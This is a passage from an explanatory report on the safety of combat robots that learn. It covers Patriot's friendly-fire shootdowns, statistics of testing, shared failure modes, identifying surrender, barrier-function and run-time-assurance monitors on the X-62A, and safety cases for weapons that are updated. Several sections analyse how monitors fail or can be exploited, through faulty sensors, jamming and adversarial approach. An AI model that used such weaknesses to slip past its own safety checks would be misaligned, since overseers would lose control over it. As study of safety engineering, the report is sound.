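The inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) puts the decision time at less than 10 seconds. The inquiry's figure deserves more weight because the inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements, but by either figure the crew had little time to question the computer.

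John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes how the second shootdown happened despite a precaution against it. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that people could take a second look before anything fired. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher fires by itself. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and shot it down.

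The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Department of Defense, blamed three shortfalls: an identification system that performed very poorly, weak links between air-defence units, and a largely automatic way of operating that would have suited a heavy missile attack but did not suit this war. In 30 days, Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights.

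When friends vastly outnumber enemies, even a very rare mistake can account for a large share of the attacks. US Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or one in every 20,500. Those two errors made up 18% of the units' 11 engagements in the campaign.

### Why the operators trusted Patriot

Army tests had shown before the war that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked. According to Hawley, software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and the operators' training did not cover it. Patriot had seemed successful in the 1991 Gulf War, and its crews, who trained largely through drills, learned to react quickly and trust the system without question.

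The general who asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that people are very bad at this kind of monitoring because their attention fades when nothing happens, and when something does happen they must first work out what is going on. He concludes that the system is fully automatic in practice if its crew is poorly trained.

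Hawley warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. He says a member of the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. This is his own account of his foresight, but the Defense Science Board also found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that brittleness (failure in unusual situations) and opacity in weapons are design problems rather than operator problems. Hawley's history supports much of this, because he traces the operators' mistakes to decisions made years earlier. But he blames trainers and commanders as well as engineers, and a better design alone would not have corrected the training.

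Software can also fail by not firing. In 1991 a software problem in a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, stopped it from tracking an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 Americans, according to a US government report quoted by The Register (2004). If engineers replaced Patriot's rules with a learned policy, they would still have to deal with misclassification, excessive trust and short decision times, and learning could make some of these problems worse and add others.

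### More skill can mean more harm

Engineers commonly calculate risk as

risk = probability of a failure × severity of the harm

Training can make a robot attack the wrong person less often but seriously injure more of the people it attacks, so a falling error rate does not prove that the robot is becoming safer. Suppose, as an invented example, that a clumsy robot attacks the wrong person once in 1,000 encounters and seriously injures 20% of the people it attacks. A well-trained robot makes the mistake half as often but seriously injures 80%. In 10,000 encounters, the clumsy robot would seriously injure two people by mistake and the well-trained one would injure four.

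The F/A-18 shootdown is an example of skill making an error worse. The track was false, and an interceptor that flew to the predicted point might have hit nothing, but a good seeker guided this one to the aircraft, and the pilot died. That seeker did not learn, so learning is only one source of this danger. More powerful motors or better sensors would also add to it. Learning matters for combat robots because it is currently the most promising way to make them good at fighting.

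The harm also depends on how long a failure lasts. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre, who helped write US policy on autonomous weapons, examines the potential for catastrophic accidents with weapons that choose their own targets. A central part of his argument, as Gizmodo relates it, is how much damage a weapon can do before a person can intervene. A person supervising a semi-autonomous weapon can stop it when it begins to fail, but a fully autonomous weapon may do much of its damage before anyone can stop it.

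For example, if a malfunctioning robot attacks someone every 10 seconds and its operator needs a minute to notice and stop it, it attacks six people. If a person has to approve each attack, the first refusal can prevent all six. But this works only if the person checks each attack before approving it. The crew that fired on the Tornado made the decision themselves, yet they accepted the computer's mistake. Scharre's argument gives a good reason to keep people in control, but Patriot's record shows that their presence alone may not limit the damage much.

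These dangers exist whether or not the weapon learned to fight. A scripted robot that chose its own targets could also attack six people in a minute. Learning increases the danger if it makes armies willing to let robots fight unsupervised where scripted ones would be useless.

### Test results can expire

Suppose a robot completes 3,000 trials without attacking a wrong target. This does not prove that it never will. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

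(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001

If a robot passes all 3,000 trials, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.1%, or one failure in 1,000 trials. A robot with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all. When no trial ends in failure, this bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials.

An upper bound of 0.1% gives little protection when a weapon encounters many friendly forces. Across the 41,000 coalition flights of 2003, it would allow 41 shootdowns. Even for a weapon that does not learn, testers would need about 61,500 trials without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that the rate is no higher than the actual 1 in 20,500.

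Learning adds to the risk of failure when the policy changes after testing, because the test's bound on the failure rate no longer applies unless engineers can show that the update did not change the relevant behaviour. This is hard to show for a neural network, where the same parameters can affect many behaviours. Repeating the full 3,000-trial test after every update would take 156,000 trials a year for a robot that changed once a week.

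Conventional software has a similar problem. After 2003 the Army developed new Patriot software to correct many of the faults that the war had exposed. Hawley reports that attacks on friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent" in an operational test. He also warned that the test crews were poorly trained, which made the results less reliable. So an update meant to remove a fault can leave much of it in place, and only a new test reveals this.

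Freezing a policy rules out untested updates, but battlefield conditions can still change. Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), argues that autonomous systems cannot be expected to perform exactly as well in use as in tests. Conflict is harsh and varied, and enemies may feed a system false data. If all 3,000 trials took place in clear weather, they do not show how the robot would perform in fog, and the formula cannot correct for this.

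Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* explains why an error that never appeared in testing is especially dangerous. If tests show that a camera confuses trees with people, soldiers can watch for that mistake. But if an infrared sensor mistakes the heat of several radiators for a group of people, and that never happened in a test, nobody has a reason to doubt the sensor until after the shooting.

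Arthur Holland Michel told UNIDIR that autonomous systems are unique because their failures are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable", but the kind of failure can sometimes be foreseen. Although nobody could have predicted which aircraft Patriot would misclassify, earlier tests had revealed this kind of error. The Army did too little about those results, so better testing would not have helped.

Learning does make such errors harder to explain. Investigators in the Tornado inquiry could read Patriot's criteria and conclude that they were too broad, but a learned policy has no equivalent list. Speaking to Popular Science, Maaike Verbruggen, then a doctoral researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, asked how a soldier could judge a machine's recommendation without knowing why the machine made it.

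### When all the copies fail together

An army can make exact copies of the software in a scripted robot or a robot with a frozen policy, so any weakness in the software is in every copy. Many robots can therefore fail at once, and the average number of failures does not measure that risk.

Suppose an army sends out 100 robots. In one case, each robot has an independent 1% chance of failing, for instance because of a loose cable. In the other, there is a 1% chance that all of them fail together, for instance because they encounter an unfamiliar kind of smoke.

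| | Independent faults | One shared trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures per mission | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that no robot fails | 37% | 99% |
| Chance that five or more fail | 0.3% | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | Practically zero | 1% |

An army can prepare for the independent faults by sending a few spare robots, but spares with the same software don't help against the shared trigger. The trigger is also harder to discover, because most missions go perfectly. After 50 missions, there is a 61% chance that the army has never seen it.

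Shared weaknesses also reduce the value of testing. If 100 identical robots complete 30 missions together without a failure, the engineers have 3,000 successful results. But for a trigger that affects all the robots at once, they have only 30 independent trials, so the upper bound is about 10% instead of 0.1%. Testing more copies under the same conditions does not improve that bound.

In *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage*, a paper for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights organisation, Eckersley (2018) argues that because weapons share code, an attacker who can hack one drone and seize it may be able to seize all of them. Similarly, an enemy who finds a physical trick that defeats a learned policy may be able to defeat every robot running that policy. The enemy also chooses when to use the trick, so the probability of the trigger occurring is no longer 1%.

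Scripted weapons also share faults, but learning adds another way for faults to spread. When a fleet pools its experience, a single bad update can give every robot a new fault. If each robot learned separately, their weaknesses would probably differ more, but the army would have to test 100 policies instead of one, which would take 300,000 trials at 3,000 per policy. There are no published data on how often fighting robots fail together, but real fleets would probably have both independent and shared faults.

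Peter Eckersley considered interactions between systems an even greater danger, especially between systems of opposing countries. He argued that these interactions would be impossible to model and could start or escalate a conflict by accident. The argument is plausible for robots that learn to fight, since two armies would not train their robots against each other in peacetime. However, it is a forecast from 2018, and it mainly concerns weapons and command systems that react without waiting for people.

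### The human-shaped target

A boxing policy earns reward for hitting a human-shaped opponent, but this reward doesn't train it to distinguish the humans it may fight from those it may not. In RoboStriker and the similar projects described earlier, the opponent was always the only other figure in the simulation, so the policies never had to make that distinction.

In a war, a robot that has learned to fight human-shaped opponents would constantly encounter people with the same shape as an enemy, including civilians, wounded people, people who surrender and friendly soldiers. The laws of war prohibit targeting civilians and fighters who are wounded or surrendering. The International Committee of the Red Cross cautions that autonomous weapons may struggle to interpret signs of surrender reliably, because this can depend on context, conduct and intent, according to a Reuters investigation carried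 by The Indian Express.

Posture alone is a poor guide to whether a person is a threat. A boxer raises both hands to guard his face, and a frightened civilian may do the same. A person on the ground may be wounded, hiding or taking aim. A soldier also uses other information, such as what the person just did, what they are saying and whether they have dropped a weapon.

Defending a robot against adversarial policies can conflict with teaching it to spare the wounded and the surrendering. The simulated humanoid that made its opponent fall by lying on the ground exposed a real weakness. Training the robot against opponents who lie or kneel until it can beat them is the obvious remedy, but it also rewards the robot for attacking people in the positions of the wounded and the surrendering. The robot therefore also has to learn when to leave such people alone, without giving enemies an easy way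 to stop it.

Designers could add civilians to the simulation and penalise every blow that hits one. A programmer labels the civilians in the simulation, but a real robot has to infer who is a civilian from its sensors. How well the penalty works also depends on which cases the programmer imagined.

A separate recognition system could choose the targets instead, and the fighting policy would start only after that system approved one. Even a fairly accurate system would make many mistakes among civilians. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 people in a neighbourhood are enemy fighters, and the system flags 95% of them and 5% of everyone else. It would flag about 48 fighters and 48 other people, so half its targets would be wrong. The fighting policy would also need a way to stop during a fight, because an opponent can surrender.

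Electronic tags could help identify friendly troops, as coded replies do for aircraft, but they could also fail. The Tornado's equipment failed without its crew knowing, and the Patriot system treated the missing reply as a sign of an enemy. Tags also would not identify civilians, who would not carry them.

There is little public evidence on how well combat robots recognise people. In October 2020 an executive of a military sensor company presented software that he said could tell military vehicles from civilian ones. In the same video, Popular Science reports, the software marked a person walking in a car park and a tree as identical targets. One demonstration from 2020 is weak evidence of what the best systems can do in 2026. But no public test appears to measure how often a combat robot recognises surrender, so a manufacturer's claim that its robot can do so should carry little weight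 for now.

Some Chinese military writers would have people identify the targets. The Indian Express reports that a July 2025 article in the PLA's newspaper discussed how robots might be authorized to fire on a living target after a human had verified it. This could prevent many errors if the person has a clear view and enough time. In hand-to-hand combat, a blow takes a fraction of a second, so the person could approve the fight but not each blow.

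A scripted robot that attacked every human shape would have the same defect. The particular danger of learning is that a robot can acquire impressive fighting skill without any judgement about people, and a video of it winning a bout shows only the skill.

### The case that learning lowers the risk

Experiments have measured some of the benefits of learning. Learned policies helped the soccer robots get up faster, and legged robots that adapted to damage or heavy loads completed more of their trials. A robot that falls less often is less likely to crush someone or leave the soldiers who depend on it without help. But these experiments measured only movement, and no public study seems to have compared how often learned and scripted combat robots attack the wrong person.

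Good evidence also supports automation in the narrow task of missile defense. In 2003, Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The Defense Science Board judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably so. Hawley, despite his criticism, accepts that a mass missile attack can require near-autonomous operation because people could not keep up. This evidence supports using fast automatic weapons against missiles, which are easier to tell from civilians than enemy soldiers are, but it is not evidence about learning.

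People make fatal identification errors too, so a robot would not have to be perfect to improve on them. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that investigators found the incident entirely avoidable and blamed rushed training, failed equipment and poor communication. In 2026 a Kuwaiti F/A-18 shot down three American F-15s by mistake, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Israel National News' *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification*. All the crews survived. These cases don't establish how often people make such errors, and no comparable figure exists for robots that learn to fight.

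Supporters also argue that robots can protect soldiers. Dennis Hong, who teaches engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Reuters that a robot becomes expendable if losing it saves a life. This argument is sound for a job that a robot can do, such as entering a building first to look for explosives. An expendable robot might even make civilians safer, because it can wait for a clearer view when a frightened soldier would shoot in self-defence. But its designers would have to make it wait, because a reward for winning quickly would encourage it to strike first.

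Mike LeBlanc, a former Marine and co-founder of Foundation Future Industries, makes a similar argument in CBN's *Could Robot Warriors Save Lives?*. He wants robots to reduce casualties, and he points out that armies already use weapons with no judgement, such as landmines, which kill whoever touches them, friend or enemy. He argues that AI can only make better decisions than that. The article gives no data on casualties or on the quality of AI's decisions, and LeBlanc's company sells the robots.

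The landmine comparison is reasonable if a robot replaces a landmine. A machine that sometimes recognises a child is better than one that never does, provided it is no more likely to meet children or attack them. But a robot, unlike a mine, can move, so it can walk into a house and look for people. Foundation's humanoids are also supposed to ride in military vehicles, carry rifles and stand behind machine guns. In those jobs they would replace soldiers, who can usually understand when a person is trying to surrender, and they would have to do so as reliably.

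## Safety limits built into the machine

Traditional verification of an autonomous control system may take hundreds of billions of hours of testing, according to an estimate cited by Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*. Engineers therefore also limit what the machine can do. They can build a limit into the training of a learned controller, or put a separate check between the trained controller and the motors. A separate check can be much simpler than the controller, which makes it easier to verify, but it can only limit what the robot can measure.

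### Limits during training

In the ramming game, the designer had to guess how large a penalty would stop the robots from wrecking each other. Constrained learning avoids this guess by keeping the harm in a separate total, the cost, and setting a ceiling on it:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

J_R(π) is the policy's average total reward per bout, J_C(π) is its average total cost per bout, and d is the highest average cost the designer accepts. If each blow that hits a bystander has a cost of 1 and d is 0.01, the limit allows an average of up to one such blow per 100 bouts.

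A common way to train such a policy is to multiply the cost by a weight and subtract the result from the reward. The training program raises the weight when the average cost is above d and lowers it when the average is below d. Suppose the weight is 5, d is 0.01, the policy hits 0.21 bystanders per bout, and the program adds ten times the excess to the weight. The excess is 0.2, so the weight rises to 7, and each bystander hit reduces the reward by 7 instead of 5 in the next round of training. The designer still has to choose d and decide what counts as a cost.

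The ceiling d applies to an average, so it permits single violations. If d is one person hit per hundred bouts, a policy can meet it by hitting one person in 100 bouts, or by hitting nobody in 999 bouts and ten people in the next. Setting d to zero would rule out both policies in principle, but the program estimates the average from a limited number of simulated bouts, and a rare accident may never occur in them. Constrained learning can reduce the average harm a policy does, but it cannot stop an individual blow.

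### Blocking listed actions

A shield is a program that checks each action the policy proposes against a list of forbidden actions and replaces any match with a permitted one. This can prevent the individual violations that constrained learning allows. Shields suit commands that are clearly either permitted or forbidden. On a robot with a rifle, for example, a shield could block the trigger command whenever the muzzle pointed outside a permitted arc.

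Whether an action is dangerous often depends on what comes next. A robot running towards a drop at 3 metres per second cannot stop in its last step, so a shield that blocks only that step acts too late. The shield needs a model of how the robot moves in order to block the run while there is still room to stop.

Punches are also hard to list, because no single set of joint targets is a punch. A shield could work on whole skills instead. But the boxer trained by Rho and colleagues threw a strong punch by switching between skills, and a shield that blocked a skill labelled "punch" could miss it.

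### A barrier around a person

A barrier function works with a measured quantity instead of a list, and restricts the robot more as that quantity approaches its limit. For the distance x between a robot and a person, the rule can be

dx/dt ≥ −k(x − x_min)

The left side is the rate of change of the distance, which is negative when the distance is shrinking. The smallest permitted distance is x_min, and k sets how sharply the robot must slow down. With x_min = 0.5 metres and k = 1 per second, the robot may close at 1.5 metres per second from 2 metres away, but only at 0.3 metres per second from 0.8 metres. If it starts 2 metres away and always approaches as fast as the rule allows, it is 1.05 metres away after one second and 0.70 metres away after two, and it never reaches 0.5 metres.

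The filter that enforces the rule changes the policy's command as little as possible. Hobbs and colleagues describe a version that searches for the permitted command closest to the policy's own. At a distance of 0.8 metres, the filter reduces a commanded closing speed of 1 metre per second to 0.3, but passes a command of 0.2 unchanged.

All of this depends on the distance reading. The table shows what happens if the sensor puts the person 0.3 metres too far away.

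| True distance | Permitted closing speed, correct sensor | Permitted closing speed, faulty sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 1.5 m/s | 1.8 m/s |
| 0.8 m | 0.3 m/s | 0.6 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 0.3 m/s |
| 0.2 m | Must retreat at 0.3 m/s | 0 |

The robot now stops 0.2 metres from the person, but its records show that it stopped at the correct 0.5 metres. Engineers who know the largest possible error in the measured distance can add it to x_min. That doesn't help if the camera misses the person altogether, because the filter then has no distance to limit.

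The robot must also be physically able to obey. If a person 0.8 metres away walks towards it at 1 metre per second, the rule requires it to back away at 0.7, which it cannot do with a wall behind it. A larger k lets the robot approach faster but demands harder braking. At 2 metres, k = 1 requires it to slow by 1.5 metres per second every second. With k = 3 the figure is 13.5, which is greater than the acceleration of gravity and too much for a walking robot on an ordinary floor. Hobbs and colleagues give a similar example of two aircraft that are still far enough apart but closing too fast to avoid a collision. A valid barrier must therefore treat a situation as unsafe if the machine can no longer get out of it, even when nothing has gone wrong yet.

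### Handing control to a simpler system

Run-time assurance uses a separate, simpler monitor to override a complex controller when the machine nears a set limit. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish three types. A filter adjusts commands slightly, as the barrier does. A switching system carries out a planned safety manoeuvre and then returns control, while a latched system keeps control until some further condition is met. The monitor can limit a neural network even if no one understands how the network reached its decision.

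Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a filter of this kind on the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School flies at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Their program constantly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre now, in this case a level turn through 180 degrees. The smallest margin to any limit along that predicted path is h. The program then blends two commands:

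command = (1 − w) × pilot's command + w × backup command

where w = e^(−βh). With β = 1, a margin of 3 gives the backup a weight of about 0.05, a margin of 0.5 gives it 0.61, and at zero the backup has full control. The pilot therefore feels a gradual takeover instead of a sudden switch.

In September 2024 the team flew 14 test scenarios in five flights. Pilots deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force, the load that a manoeuvre puts on the aircraft and the people in it. The aircraft stayed above its altitude floor and out of the forbidden airspace, but the load exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the real aircraft responded in a more complicated way than the filter's simplified model. Singletary and colleagues still report 100% success. The overshoot was harmless here, but a mathematical guarantee based on a model applies to the real machine only as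 far as the model matches it.

The filter supervised a human in these flights. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) applied a similar filter to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, but only in a simulation of the X-62A, where the network only had to hold steady, level flight. A network trained to dogfight would probably reach the filter's limits far more often.

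### Learning agents against crewed fighters

By then, learning agents had flown the real X-62A under an older safety system. Some came from the DARPA programme that had run the AlphaDogfight Trials. The Air Force Research Laboratory counts 12 flights by AI agents between 1 and 16 December 2022. The dogfighting tests used simulated opponents. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but some differences from the simulation results.

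In September 2023 the agents flew against F-16s with human pilots. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, gives the official totals of 21 test flights and more than 100,000 changed lines of flight-critical software. The team started with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes, where the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered the remaining distance in 1.1 seconds.

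Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that all 21 flights took place before the dogfights and gives the speed as Mach 2. The official version is more likely to be right about the flights, because a Defense Department update quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* says they took place from December 2022 to September 2023.

These flights are good evidence that a learned agent can control a real fighter close to another aircraft. They provide little evidence of how well it fights, because officials refused to disclose who won, according to Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. The 21 flights were also split among different agents and software versions, so each version flew only a little. Four organisations supplied agents for the first flights alone, and engineers sometimes revised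 the flight-control software within a day.

One of the four, Shield AI, describes its part in *Autonomy for the World*. It trained agents in simulation against a league of increasingly strong opponents. Before a live flight, an agent was expected to win more than 90% of the matches it started on the offensive and lose fewer than 10% of those it started on the defensive. In early test flights, pilots found the AI closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. They suggested tying the closing speed to the distance from the target, and the engineers added this rule to the training. The rule resembles the barrier around a person, except that it shaped the agent's habits and did not override its commands in the air. Shield AI reports an immediate improvement in safety and precision but gives no figures.

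### What the monitor guaranteed

The X-62A's monitor dates from the late 1990s and checks more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot on board. Hobbs and colleagues explain that these trips confine experiments to a small part of what an F-16 can do, which leaves the pilot room to recover.

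The Test Pilot School left this system unchanged for the AI flights. Its chief test pilot, Bill Gray, called the agents "completely unproven robots," but he trusted the monitor enough to say that every test was low risk, meaning no more dangerous than normal F-16 flying.

Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to use their switch to disengage the AI during the dogfights. This is some evidence that the agents flew safely, but a pilot's switch and an automatic trip are separate safeguards, and no public account gives the number of automatic trips. That number would help show how far the agents kept within the limits by themselves and how far they depended on the monitor.

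It is also unclear whether the monitor protected the other aircraft. Shield AI lists a separation of at least 1,000 feet and an altitude of at least 10,000 feet among the criteria for stopping an engagement, and says that "near-zero safety violations" were a priority. According to the Defense Department update, the team trained and tested the agents to avoid collisions and follow combat training rules "in advance of formal verification methods". So separation seems to have depended largely on what the agents had learned and on the pilots in both aircraft. None of the safeguards tested whether an agent could choose a lawful target, because the opponent had already been designated.

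### The flights of 2025 and 2026

In late 2025 the Test Pilot School and Lockheed Martin tested missile-dodging agents on the X-62A. Aerospace America reports about half a dozen flights with at least five agents, all against simulated missiles. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points and says engineers could revise an agent and load it into the aircraft within hours.

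Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) presents the project as a successful escape. Participants told Aerospace America that some of the missiles were impossible to avoid and that they mainly wanted to know whether behaviour learned in simulation would carry over to flight. All agreed it did. The crew took over whenever an agent exceeded the safety parameters, but the article does not report how often this happened.

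One agent turned left by banking right and pushing the nose down, which no pilot would expect. The manoeuvre lifted the crew out of their seats. A monitor that checks only loads and speeds would allow even a very strange manoeuvre if both stayed within limits. That is acceptable in empty airspace, but soldiers beside an armed robot also need to predict what it will do.

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) objected that the X-62A tests lacked real-world sensors, contested environments and uncooperative adversaries. The next flights addressed the lack of sensors. In April 2026 an agent used a live infrared sensor to intercept a crewed T-38 jet, and Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in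 Test*, the AI locked on to the target itself, a task human operators had performed in earlier tests. None of the accounts describes the T-38 trying to escape or deceive the sensor, so the objections about contested environments and uncooperative adversaries still stand.

Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that a parallel programme that month tested "enhanced safety rules" to keep autonomous vehicles within limits set by their users. He doesn't describe how the rules work or how often they intervened. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying a converted standard F-16. Its pilot can switch between human and AI control, and every aircraft in these programmes still carried someone who could take over.

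### Stopping a robot that has to balance

Singletary and colleagues suggest that their method could also protect legged robots. The method needs a model of the machine's motion, a safety limit that can be measured and a backup manoeuvre that ends somewhere safe. An aircraft can return to level flight, which gives the pilot time to think, but a standing humanoid has no such resting state because its motors must constantly correct its balance.

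An ordinary emergency stop cuts a machine's power, either immediately or after it has come to rest. Cutting the power makes a standing humanoid fall. If a robot 1.3 metres tall toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the ground at about 6 metres per second. A real robot's knees would probably buckle, but a 35-kilogram G1 would still land on anyone underneath. Kneeling or sitting down first is safer, but it takes time and needs working motors and a working balance controller, which may be the parts that have failed. A sensible design would tell the robot to kneel or sit, then cut the power if it did not.

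Standards for such machines are still being developed. In 2025 the International Organization for Standardization was drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. The same year, a study group of the engineering association IEEE named stability as one of the areas in which humanoids need new standards. This work is useful for emergency stops, but it mainly concerns civilian robots. These can slow down or stop when a person comes too close, whereas a combat robot that did so would be easy to defeat.

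A well-known malfunction shows that even a simple check can matter. In a video that spread in May 2025, a Unitree H1, an adult-sized humanoid, was hanging from a small crane when it suddenly thrashed its arms and legs beside two men. Online accounts blamed a coding error, but Unitree does not appear to have publicly confirmed this.

A similar incident that July has a better explanation. An H1 belonging to REK, a company that stages robot fights, thrashed while suspended. REK's head, Cix Liv, said the team had run a full-body policy while the robot's feet were off the ground. This makes sense, because a policy trained to balance on a floor works by pushing the legs against it. In the air its corrections have little effect, and it may make larger ones. Liv's account does not establish what happened in May, and no independent investigation seems to have confirmed it. If he is right, a monitor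 that kept the policy from starting until the feet carried weight would have prevented the July incident.

### When hitting people is the task

Engineers can easily set limits on foot pressure and distance, but fighting is much harder to limit. A barrier that keeps the robot 0.5 metres from every person also stops it from landing a punch. Engineers could switch the barrier off for enemies, but no sensor can directly measure whether someone is an enemy. Recognition software can estimate the probability, but the barrier would then protect people only as well as the software classifies them.

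The mathematics of a barrier is also poorly suited to combat, because it relies on distance changing gradually, so that the robot can slow down before it reaches the limit. A soldier who surrenders becomes a protected person in an instant, perhaps while the robot's fist is already moving. At 5 metres per second, the fist travels half a metre in a tenth of a second.

Some limits from the X-62A carry over because they don't depend on who the opponent is. A geofence could keep a robot inside one building. A monitor could lock its weapon when it points outside a permitted arc, or cap the speed of its fists. The cap is especially useful in sparring, since the energy of a blow grows with the square of its speed. If the moving part of the arm has an effective mass of 2 kilograms, a punch at 2 metres per second carries 4 joules and one at 6 metres per second carries 36. In battle, however, commanders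 would have little use for a robot limited to weak punches, and a geofence doesn't protect civilians inside the building.

An enemy can also exploit the robot's safety limits. Anyone who knows about the distance barrier can walk towards the robot to make it back into a ditch, and jamming its positioning signal could defeat the geofence. The pilots who attacked the X-62A's limits in 2024 ran the right sort of test, but a test of a combat robot would also have to include interference with the sensors that the monitor relies on.

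## Testing and approval of weapons that learn

Even if a monitor caps the speed of a robot's fists, someone still has to decide from test results whether the robot is safe enough to send out. An update to the robot's learned policy can make those results out of date.

### What a safety case assumes

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. British defence projects have long had to produce one. Suppose the claim is that a boxing robot will not strike anyone outside a marked ring. The safety case might argue that the robot's policy turns it back at the edge, and that a separate monitor stops the robot if the policy fails to do so. Several thousand trials would support the first claim, and separate tests of the monitor would support the second.

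If engineers then retrain the policy, the monitor's tests remain valid, but the trials of the old policy no longer support the claim, even if the new policy is safer. Moving the robot from the ring to a street would also invalidate the argument, because it covered only the ring.

Richard Hawkins, Colin Paterson and colleagues at the University of York set out a well-known method for building such a case around machine learning in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2021), known as AMLAS. It has six stages, from defining the scope of the safety problem to deploying the finished model, and engineers return to an earlier stage if a later one reveals a problem. AMLAS deals with supervised learning, in which each training example comes with a correct answer. A robot learning to box has no such answers to learn from, and York researchers have since worked on a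 version for reinforcement learning.

### Freeze, limit or exclude

Safety engineers disagree about what to do when a tested policy could be improved.

The simplest way to approve a weapon that learns is to freeze its model after validation and treat any later version as a new product. AMLAS fits this approach because its verification stage tests a finished model. The machine-learning guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies civil aircraft, fits it too. Issue 2 (2024) covers models that finish training before approval and excludes both online learning and reinforcement learning. A proposed Issue 3 (2026) would add reinforcement learning. That would help with a policy trained by trial and error in a simulator, but it would not by itself allow the policy to keep learning in flight.

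EASA has no authority over weapons, but the comparison shows the drawback of freezing. An airline can usually wait for a new approval, whereas an army whose robots can all be beaten by the same trick loses robots while it waits.

A more flexible approach is to approve certain changes in advance. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015), by Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli, proposes updating a system's safety argument as evidence arrives from its use. The US Food and Drug Administration applies a related idea to medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a plan that describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what their effects might be. If the agency accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make changes that conform to it without a new application.

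The plan might let engineers retrain how a fighting robot chooses among punches it has already shown it can throw safely, but not add new punches. Every update would also have to pass a fixed set of tests.

Engineers should compare every update with the version that officials approved, rather than with the previous night's version. If each night's policy is allowed to fail 1% more often than the one before, the failure rate can double in 70 nights, because 1.01⁷⁰ ≈ 2.

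The other detail is how often the test runs. The 3,000-trial test described earlier gives a policy that fails slightly more than once in 1,000 encounters about a 5% chance of passing. If retraining produces one such policy a week, the chance that at least one passes within a year is

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 0.93

or 93%. A test that is strict enough for a single approval can be too weak for a nightly routine.

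The most cautious position is that weapons should not use machine learning for any function that can kill. People often attribute this view to Missy Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who teaches engineering at George Mason University, but her published proposals are narrower. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she argued that such weapons should have to perform better than people in testing. In 2025, she called for a ban on using generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, to control weapons in any way. A control program trained for boxing is not generative AI, so that ban would not cover it.

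The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target humans, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Such a treaty would ban a robot that chose people to fight, whether it had learned to fight or followed a script.

It is practical to keep learning out of the control of a robot's rifle, because a learned policy can handle the walking while fixed rules and a person control the trigger. A boxing robot can't be divided this way, because the arms and legs that keep it upright are also its weapons. The remaining options are to freeze its policy or to let it keep learning within limits. Continued learning would need a much better test than anyone has published for a policy that fights people.

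### What the US directive requires after a change

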